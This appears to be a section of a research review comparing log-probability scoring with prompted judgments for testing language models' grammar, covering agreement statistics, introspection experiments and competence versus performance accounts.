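| Model | Base, probability | Base, forced choice | Tuned, probability | Tuned, forced choice |
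|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 84.2% | 73.2% | 79.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 85.6% | 84.4% | 76.1% | 82.3% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 80.9% | 54.5% | 79.2% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 80.4% | 71.4% | 78.1% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3.5 (35B) | 83.5% | 81.9% | 82.4% | 80.5% |
| TinyAya (3B) | 76.7% | 55.0% | 74.6% | 54.8% |

Log-probability scoring was more accurate than prompting in every model except the tuned Gemma 4. Tuning slightly lowered that model's forced-choice accuracy, and prompting came out ahead only because tuning lowered its log-probability accuracy more. Chen and Jumelet showed each pair in only one order, so a preference for answering "1" or "2" could have greatly reduced the forced-choice accuracy of Llama and TinyAya.

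When Gemma 4 was scored by its probabilities, 14.5% of all pairs went from right to wrong after tuning, and 2.9% went from wrong to right. The base model had tended to get the lost pairs right by only a small margin. The 43 lost pairs in English included simple ones such as "The points system acts" against "\*act", and 37 of them had no misleading noun between subject and verb.

Adding a line such as "This is a sentence in German", written in German, before each sentence raised the probability method's average from 81.9% to 84.0% in base models and from 78.3% to 80.6% in tuned ones. The gain was largest in languages with little text on the web. The technique resembles in-template LP, but the added line names the language and doesn't mention grammar.

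### Closed models and models that reason first

Outside researchers cannot run this comparison on most of the leading models, because LP requires the probability of every token in a sentence the researcher supplies. Hu and Levy left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 in 2023 because OpenAI gave no access to token probabilities for its chat models. Song and colleagues tested only open models for the same reason. If an interface reported probabilities only for the words a model writes, a researcher could compute P(Yes) but not LP.

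Some studies use different methods for different models. *CxMP* (2026), which tests whether models understand what grammatical constructions mean, scores most models by mean log-probability but asks GPT-5 to choose the more likely sentence. A difference in scores between GPT-5 and the other models could therefore come from either the model or the method.

The available results for closed models come only from prompting, and they depend heavily on the items. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 score 0.72 or 0.73 on *M-GATE*'s ranking measure, but linguists chose its items because they were hard for current models. *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (2026), a study of feedback for language learners, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and the much older GPT-4o each caught 38 of 39 grammar errors, while GPT-5 caught all 39. That test is too easy to distinguish between the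 models. Liu and Reiter found that models agreed with people more closely on the forms of words than on contrasts that depend on meaning.

Reasoning makes yes/no probabilities harder to use. A model that reasons first may write many different chains of thought, and its overall probability of answering yes is

P(Yes) = Σ P(r) · P(Yes | r)

where the sum runs over every possible chain of thought, r. Nobody can compute this sum, and by the end of one chain the answer is usually close to certain. A researcher therefore has to ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. If P(Yes) is really 0.90 for the good sentence and 0.70 for the bad one, asking ten times about each ranks them correctly about 81% of the time, produces a tie 12% of the time and reverses them 7% of the time. Reading the probabilities directly would give the right order every time.

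There is little evidence on whether reasoning makes grammar judgments more accurate. *Explain-then-Process* asks a language model to explain the relevant rule, then gives the explanation to the model that judges the minimal pair, with or without step-by-step reasoning. GPT, Claude and Llama models identified errors in English, Chinese and Russian more consistently when they had the explanation. But when a large model writes the explanation for a small one, the improvement may partly reflect the large model's knowledge.

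Reasoning models can also fail to answer because they run out of tokens. With a limit of 1,500 tokens, GPT-5 used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing for 15 of the 20 sentences in *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind*. With 4,096 tokens, it completed 19. A researcher who counted empty answers as wrong would have badly underestimated GPT-5. Chen and Jumelet turned reasoning off in the models that had it, so their scores reflect immediate answers.

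### Why the results disagree

Model size explains much of the change since 2023, because it affects accuracy more with prompting than with probability scoring. Chen and Jumelet compared the two methods in tuned Gemma 3 models of different sizes. In the seven languages with the most web text, probability scoring was more accurate by 22.8 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter model and by 3.8 points in the 27-billion-parameter model. But size is a poor predictor of prompting accuracy across model families. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 base model scored 73.6% on BLiMP with yes/no questions, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 81.7% on White and Arase's version.

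Instruction tuning often makes a model better at answering questions and its probabilities less useful. Comparing both methods on a tuned model therefore tends to favour prompting, and comparing them on a base model tends to favour probability. A more even comparison gives each method the version of the model that suits it:

| Model and material | Base model, probability after an introductory line | Tuned model, prompting |
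|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, BLiMP | 84.4% | 88.9% (yes/no) |
| Gemma-4-31B, English pairs with controlled word frequency | 80.0% | 88.3% (yes/no) |
| Llama-3-70B, CLiMP | 85.7% | 76.9% (yes/no) |
| Gemma-4-31B, MultiBLiMP | 88.4% | 82.3% (forced choice) |

Prompting is still more accurate in English, and LP is still more accurate on the Chinese and multilingual pairs. One possible reason is that these models were trained much more on answering questions in English and about English. Results from two Chinese companies' models give this explanation mixed support. Qwen2's base version was the only one to give more accurate yes/no answers than LP on CLiMP, but Yi-1.5 did much better with LP. Differences between the collections may also matter, since MultiBLiMP tests only agreement and some of CLiMP's labels are questionable.

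Ide and colleagues found forced choice less accurate than yes/no prompting, while Pasternak found it more accurate. The scoring rule may explain the difference, because only Pasternak's scoring cancels a preference for one letter. The difference could also come from Pasternak's stress pairs, which depend on a context and are easier to judge side by side. A rerun of Ide and colleagues' prompts in both orders would be needed to show how much the scoring matters.

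A lead of one or two points for either method could come from pairs whose labels native speakers don't support. Tang and Qu point out that templates can produce pairs in which native speakers don't see the intended contrast. In White and Arase's sample of 720 pairs, at least two of the three speakers supported the label on 82.4%. On most of the rest, the speakers couldn't decide.

Which method is more accurate overall can depend on the mix of constructions tested. On White and Arase's reflexive pairs, LP scored 65.3% and yes/no prompting 90.5%. On the long-distance question-word pairs, LP scored 95.7% and yes/no prompting 75.5%. In a test set with equal numbers of both, yes/no prompting would lead by 83.0% to 80.5%. If three-quarters were question-word pairs and the rest reflexive pairs, LP would lead by 88.1% to 79.3%.

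## Whether the two methods measure the same knowledge

Two methods can have the same accuracy and still fail on different sentence pairs. In the study by Babarytskyi and colleagues, MamayLM, a Ukrainian adaptation of Gemma 3, scored 86.8% with log-probability and 86.7% with forced choice. With these scores, the methods could have failed on almost exactly the same pairs, or on entirely different pairs and so disagreed on 26.5% of the collection.

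Babarytskyi and colleagues applied McNemar's test, which compares the number of pairs that only one method gets right with the number that only the other gets right. They found no difference for MamayLM and concluded that the methods agree. But this result shows only that the two counts are similar, and both could be large.

### Agreement beyond chance

Even unrelated methods will often agree if both are usually right. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this. Social scientists use it to measure how far two people agree when they rate the same things. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used it to find out whether image-recognition networks fail on the same pictures as people. The formula is

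κ = (a − e) / (1 − e)

where a is the observed agreement, meaning the share of items on which both methods are right or both are wrong. The agreement expected by chance, e, follows from the two accuracies p₁ and p₂:

e = p₁ · p₂ + (1 − p₁) · (1 − p₂)

Two methods that are each 85% accurate would agree on 74.5% of pairs even if their failures had nothing to do with each other. For 1,000 pairs, the possibilities look like this:

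| Overlap of the failures | Both right | Only probability right | Only prompting right | Both wrong | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 850 | 0 | 0 | 150 | 1 |
| Partial | 754 | 96 | 96 | 54 | 0.25 |
| As expected by chance | 722 | 128 | 128 | 22 | 0 |
| None | 700 | 150 | 150 | 0 | −0.18 |

With a κ of 0.25, prompting succeeds on 96 of the 150 pairs that probability gets wrong.

A high κ doesn't prove that two methods draw on the same knowledge. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two sorting algorithms that work differently but always return the same list. Two methods may also agree because some items are hard for any method. For the tuned 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, Babarytskyi and colleagues report that only probability was right on 10.4% of pairs and only forced choice on 6.9%. With accuracies of 76.6% for probability and 73.1% for forced choice, this gives a κ of about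 0.54. But a fifth of their pairs test the vocative, on which most models do badly with both methods, and that alone raises κ.

A low κ can also mislead, because κ can't be high when the two accuracies are far apart, as *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows. If one method scores 85% and the other 95%, κ can't exceed 0.46, even if the weaker method misses every pair that the stronger one misses. If exactly one method is perfect, κ is zero however many pairs the other misses.

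### How closely answers follow probabilities

Hu and Levy used a finer measure than right or wrong. For each item, they calculated how strongly the model's probabilities favoured one option and how strongly its answer to a prompt favoured the same option, then correlated the two across items. They did this for four tasks, listed here from the closest to next-word prediction to the furthest from it:

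- predicting the last word of a sentence
- choosing between two last words ("The archer released the arrow" or "interview")
- judging a single sentence
- choosing between two sentences

For the word-prediction task, they recorded only the probability of the actual last word, with and without a question.

They also ranked their three wordings by how close the sentence was to the point where the model had to answer. In the closest, the question "What word is most likely to come next in the following sentence?" came just before the unfinished sentence, so the model only had to continue it. In the most distant, the prompt quoted the unfinished sentence, included a request for the best next word and ended with "Answer:".

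The correlation generally weakened as the task moved away from word prediction and the wording became less direct. Even the word-prediction results are informative, because a model that answered the word-prediction question perfectly would give the same probabilities with or without the question.

The trend could also come from random answering rather than separate knowledge. Harder questions produce more random answers, which don't correlate with other scores. Some of the six models were at chance on the grammar prompts, and the published correlations are averages over all six. A fairer test would use only models that score above chance on those prompts.

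### Twenty-one models and eight prompts

Song and colleagues ran such a test on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, OLMo 2 and Mistral families. They used 670 BLiMP pairs, ten from each sentence type, and 378 pairs from *Linguistic Inquiry* whose sentences differ by one word.

Five of their eight prompts were forced choices between two sentences. Three of these asked which sentence was better English, grammatically correct, or more acceptable, and two asked which the model was more likely to produce, with and without the phrase "as a large language model". The other three prompts showed one sentence and asked whether it was grammatical, whether it was acceptable, or whether the model would produce it. All eight asked for "1" or "2" as the answer. The researchers presented the forced-choice pairs in both orders and compared the single-sentence answers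 within each pair, so a general preference for one answer cancelled out.

Every model scored above chance with both methods, but prompting scored higher than probability scoring only in models with at least 70 billion parameters. In Song and colleagues' regression, predicted accuracy with probability scoring rises only from about 84% at 1.5 billion parameters to 86% at 405 billion, while predicted accuracy with prompting rises from 76% to 93%. The two lines cross at about 14 billion parameters, so 70 billion is a convenient place to divide these models rather than a point where something changes.

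Both methods were accurate, but κ between them was only around 0.25 across models and prompts. The gap in accuracy can't explain this, because the fitted accuracies at either end of the size range would allow a κ above 0.6. The methods still didn't agree closely when prompts asked which sentence the model was more likely to produce, which is close to asking for its probabilities.

Noise could still explain part of the disagreement. When a model only slightly prefers one sentence, a small change in the prompt can reverse the preference, so even two wordings of the same question will produce different answers on some pairs. Geirhos and colleagues had a baseline for this in their study because they also measured how consistently people erred with one another. The natural baseline here would be κ between two prompts, or between plain LP and LP after an introductory line. Without it, we can conclude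 from a κ of 0.25 that the methods are far from interchangeable, but not that they measure different knowledge.

### Testing for introspection

When a linguist asks a person whether a sentence is acceptable, the answer is supposed to reveal knowledge that the person also uses in speaking. Song and colleagues call this introspection, and asked whether a model's answers reveal the knowledge behind its own probabilities in the same way. Their test works as follows:

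1. For each pair, they subtract the log-probability of the ungrammatical sentence from that of the grammatical one. This gives the model's direct preference.
2. They calculate the model's prompted preference for the grammatical sentence from the log-probabilities of "1" and "2".
3. They correlate model A's prompted preferences with its own direct preferences, and then with the direct preferences of every other model B.
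4. They check whether A's answers match A's own probabilities better than those of a model B that is almost the same as A.

The test would prove little without the last step, since Llama's answers might match Llama's probabilities better than they match Qwen's simply because the two companies trained their models on different text. Felix Binder and colleagues earlier reported that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same facts. Song and colleagues object that this could reflect differences between the models rather than any special access a model has to itself.

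They therefore measured similarity in two ways. The first ranked models from most to least similar, starting with the same model, followed by a copy from another training run, the base or tuned version of the same model, another model from the same family, and an unrelated model. The second was the correlation between two models' direct preferences, which doesn't involve prompts. For the main analysis, they kept 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, because pairs that every model gets right provide little information about individual models.

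The models' answers carried information, since they tended to match another model's probabilities better when the two models were more alike. But a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict. On the 294 pairs, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. It was reliably higher than only the correlation with unrelated models' probabilities, by about 0.03.

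When the regression also controlled for the correlation between two models' direct preferences, a model's answers matched its own probabilities slightly less well than expected. This may be because the regression fits a straight line, and not because models are worse at predicting themselves. A model's direct preferences correlate perfectly with themselves, which puts these cases at the far end of the scale, where a straight line may overestimate the match.

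The clearest comparison uses eight OLMo models. At each of two sizes, the developers had trained three versions on the same data in a different order, and the final model averages their weights. Song and colleagues also tested word prediction, with 1,000 items in each of four sets. Two sets used real sentences from Wikipedia and recent news, and the model had to choose between the actual last word and an equally common one. The other two used nonsense sentences and random words, where no answer is correct and the two methods can't agree merely because both are right. These are the results for the OLMo models:

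| Material | Correlation of answers with another OLMo model's probabilities | Change when the probabilities are the model's own |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, 294 disputed pairs | 0.145 | −0.011 |
| Grammar, all pairs | 0.362 | +0.001 |
| Wikipedia | 0.354 | +0.007 |
| News | 0.395 | +0.003 |
| Nonsense sentences | 0.155 | +0.006 |
| Random words | 0.180 | +0.008 |

None of the changes differs reliably from zero. An analysis of only the models with at least 70 billion parameters also revealed no introspection.

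### What the null result supports

The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that a model answers grammar questions by accurately reporting its own sentence probabilities. If it did, the correlation between answers and probabilities would be close to 1, but it is low. This is arguably better evidence than the lack of an advantage for the model's own probabilities, because that advantage would be small even if models did introspect a little.

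Suppose that a model's answers consist of its own direct preferences plus unrelated noise, and that the two correlate at r. If a sister model's direct preferences correlate with the model's own at s, the answers should correlate with the sister's at r · s. The expected advantage is then

r − r · s = r · (1 − s)

For the full set of grammar pairs, r is about 0.36, so the advantage would be 0.036 with a hypothetical s of 0.9 and 0.007 with an s of 0.98. On the disputed pairs, where r is about 0.145, an s of 0.9 gives an advantage of about 0.015. Eight models are too few to rule out differences that small. The more alike the sister models are, the better they control for similarity, but the smaller any effect can be. Song and colleagues acknowledge that other settings, such as larger closed models, might produce a positive result, and Pasternak stresses that their conclusion rests on null results.

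The test also treats sentence probability as the true measure of what a model knows. That is questionable, because Wang and colleagues found a signal of grammaticality in models' internal states that correlates only weakly with probability. If a prompt made the model use this signal, its answers would draw on its knowledge of grammar but still fail the test. So the evidence doesn't establish that "explicit" and "implicit" knowledge of grammar are dissociated in models. The two outputs may have a common source and diverge only in the last steps.

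Later studies of introspection used other tasks, so none replicates the grammar experiment. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) tested whether four GPT and Gemini models could report their temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a factual sentence. They judged their own temperature no better than another model's.

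*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion with tasks such as predicting which word would appear at a given position in a model's own reply. On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (p = 0.021). But the comparison didn't control for how similar the models were, so it is open to the same objection as Binder's. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that such findings might be reconciled if models predict themselves better by using their own learned abstractions, without explicit awareness of how they process text.

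Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set a stricter standard, requiring that a test of introspection not be solvable from the input alone and that the report come from a representation of the model's own states. They re-examined experiments in which models had predicted labels derived from their own internal states, and found that simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the models. Accuracy is likewise no evidence of introspection about grammar, since the sentences contain everything needed to judge them.

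### Competence and performance

The two methods disagree in both directions, and any account of what they measure has to explain both. A model may give "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" a higher probability than the version with "is", but pick the version with "is" when asked which is grammatically correct. The reverse can happen with the Ukrainian vocative. A model may give "Oleh, zaidy" ("Oleh, come in"), which uses the ordinary form of the name, a higher probability than "Olezhe, zaidy", but answer that "Olezhe, zaidy" is the standard form.

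Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge under particular conditions. Many English speakers know how relative clauses work but still get lost in "The mayor the reporter the editor hired phoned resigned" because their memory is limited.

Hu and Levy suggest that if language models have anything like a distinction between competence and performance, the information in their sentence probabilities corresponds to competence and their answers to prompts to performance. A model predicts the next token whenever it runs, but answering a question about grammar places extra demands on it. Giving a model worked examples in the prompt, or room to reason before answering, can also correct its mistakes, which suggests that it already had at least some of the knowledge it seemed to lack. *Agentic Large Language Models*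 (2026) makes a similar point about tests of whether models understand false beliefs, where a base model that can't answer in the required format may still show the relevant ability in the probabilities it gives to different completions.

This account easily explains the cabinet example by saying that the model knows agreement but fails to apply it to the question. The Ukrainian example is harder to explain, because performance shouldn't exceed competence. Lucky guesses or flaws in the probability comparison, such as the extra tokens that the vocative form often needs, could explain a few such cases, but not a model that does much better with prompts across a whole collection. The tuned 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, for example, did far worse than its base version with LP but better with yes/no prompting. If LP measured competence, the model would have lost much of its grammatical knowledge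 while becoming better at reporting it. White and Arase suggest, more plausibly, that tuning makes the judgments easier to elicit and the raw probabilities harder to interpret.

The account can still hold if sentence probability is also a kind of performance that depends on the message, length and style as well as the grammar. *XCOMPS* (2025), a multilingual test of conceptual knowledge, partly adopts this view by treating prompted answers as performance, internal states as competence, and probabilities as something in between. This would explain how prompted answers can be more accurate than probabilities, but it would be odd to count information in internal states as competence if the model never uses it.

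Katzir rejects the distinction for language models altogether. Hu and Levy quote him as saying that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". His best argument is that a person who gets lost in the sentence about the mayor can recover by rereading it and taking more time, whereas extra time and resources, he held in 2023, did not help a language model. Hu and Levy take him to mean that the weights and the preceding text fix the probabilities of the next token, and that the model always computes them in full, so it has no tired or distracted state to recover from.

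Models that write out their reasoning before they answer have weakened this argument, since they do use extra time and often benefit from it. Katzir could reply that the reasoning is new text, so the model is responding to a different input. The reply is consistent, but it makes competence depend on the input. In the cabinet example, the model would be competent at agreement when it continues a text and incompetent when it answers a question. In the Ukrainian example, it would be the other way round. That describes the behaviour correctly but leaves open whether the model knows the rule. It also weakens part of Katzir's own case against language models, which relied on asking ChatGPT which of two sentences was better. On this view, a wrong answer shows that the model is not competent at answering that question, but it may still follow the rule when it writes.

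### Facts about grammar

Pasternak considers the possibility that prompted answers express factual knowledge. Training text includes style guides, textbooks and forum posts by language learners, so a model could learn that a plural subject takes a plural verb the same way it learns the capital of France. If so, a high score with prompts would be little evidence of the knowledge the model uses to write.

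This account explains the Ukrainian example best. The model's training data would have included statements that standard Ukrainian requires the vocative, and also a great deal of text in which people don't use it. The model would then state the rule when asked but follow common usage when predicting text. People do this too, as when they write "who" despite knowing that a schoolteacher would want "whom". In the cabinet example, the model would have learned agreement from usage but failed to apply the stated rule to the sentence. That explanation is less convincing because subject-verb agreement is so widely taught, and confusion about the question seems a likelier cause.

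Two points don't fit well with a pure version of this account. First, models can judge some things that textbooks hardly mention. Forced-choice prompting still worked for larger models when Pasternak marked stress with random symbols, which no grammar book could have covered. Second, a model needs more than a stated rule to judge a sentence. To apply "a plural subject takes a plural verb" to the cabinet sentence, it has to work out that the subject is "keys", which already requires some knowledge of structure.

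### Comprehension and production

Pasternak prefers another reading, in which neither method has priority. A language model has to interpret the text it receives and generate a suitable continuation, and the two tasks may require different knowledge. Sentence probabilities would then be loosely comparable to production, and prompted judgments to comprehension. On this view, Song's results don't make prompting second-rate, because comprehension matters as much to the model's task as production does.

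In the Ukrainian example, the model would recognize a form that it would rarely write, much as people understand dialects they don't speak. In the cabinet example, the model would produce the right verb but not notice the wrong one in a text it reads. Pasternak acknowledges that question-answering skills complicate this interpretation, since a small model may understand a sentence but be unable to answer whether it is grammatical.

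The two methods don't cleanly separate reading from writing. In both, the model processes "The keys to the cabinet" with the same weights. Log-probability scoring then measures the probability of "are" at that point, while yes/no prompting measures the probability of an answer several words later.

Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, looked for a difference between the two roles in token probabilities. They had Llama-3.1-8B write poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals, then recalculated the probability of each token in those poems after other prompts. Some prompts again asked for a poem ("I would like you to write a poem about a hedgehog"), while others presented the poem for evaluation ("Here is a poem about a hedgehog, please rate the poem").

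Moving from one request to another changed a token's probability by at most 0.024, averaged over the poems. Moving from a request to an evaluation changed it by 0.028 to 0.040. The difference appeared in all five models tested and shrank as the poem went on.

This shows that the role implied by a prompt affects a model's predictions, but it only weakly supports the existence of separate comprehension knowledge. Poems submitted for rating may differ from poems a chatbot writes on request, and if so, a good predictor should assign different probabilities to their words. The study also measured only probabilities, so it can't show whether a model's judgments draw on anything else. Marklová and colleagues report that another group had tested models for a known human asymmetry. People are more inclined to link an ambiguous pronoun to the subject when they interpret a sentence than when they continue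 one. Some large models showed a weaker version of this asymmetry, which often disappeared or reversed with a different prompt.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

One informative experiment would be to make the yes/no question easier to answer without teaching the model any grammar, for instance by adding worked examples about unrelated constructions. If the model's answers are an imperfect report of its competence, and its probabilities reflect that competence, the answers should move closer to its probabilities, even where those are wrong. If the model is instead repeating facts it learned about grammar, its answers should move towards the textbook answer. Items like the Ukrainian vocative, where usage and the textbook conflict, would be the most useful.

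Researchers could also train one copy of a model on text that follows an invented agreement rule but never mentions it, and another copy on statements of the rule with no examples. If the first copy could then judge sentences by the rule when asked, its answers would have to draw on what it had learned from usage. If the second copy could state the rule but the probabilities it assigned to sentences didn't change, that would support the view that answers draw on a separate store of facts.

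Naphade and colleagues did something similar on a small scale. They trained Qwen3-8B to start its replies with certain arbitrary words, and afterwards it was better at answering questions such as "What will my first word likely be?" However, the model might start this answer with those words out of habit, without knowing that it has the habit. An invented grammar rule would avoid this problem if the only possible answers were "1" and "2".

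Testing the comprehension account requires questions about meaning whose answers depend on grammar. In "The keys to the cabinet that are rusty are missing", the first "are" shows that the keys are rusty, and changing it to "is" would mean that the cabinet is. A researcher could ask the model what is rusty without mentioning grammar. If prompted judgments measure comprehension, a model's errors on them should match its errors on such questions better than they match its errors in LP. Pasternak also recommends prompts that test language without asking for a judgment about it, and suggests writing computer code as one such task.

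The most direct evidence would come from shifting a model's internal state along a direction that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. If the shift changed both a sentence's probability and the model's yes/no answer about it, the two methods would share at least one source. If it changed only one of them, that would be much stronger evidence of separate knowledge than a low correlation between the methods.
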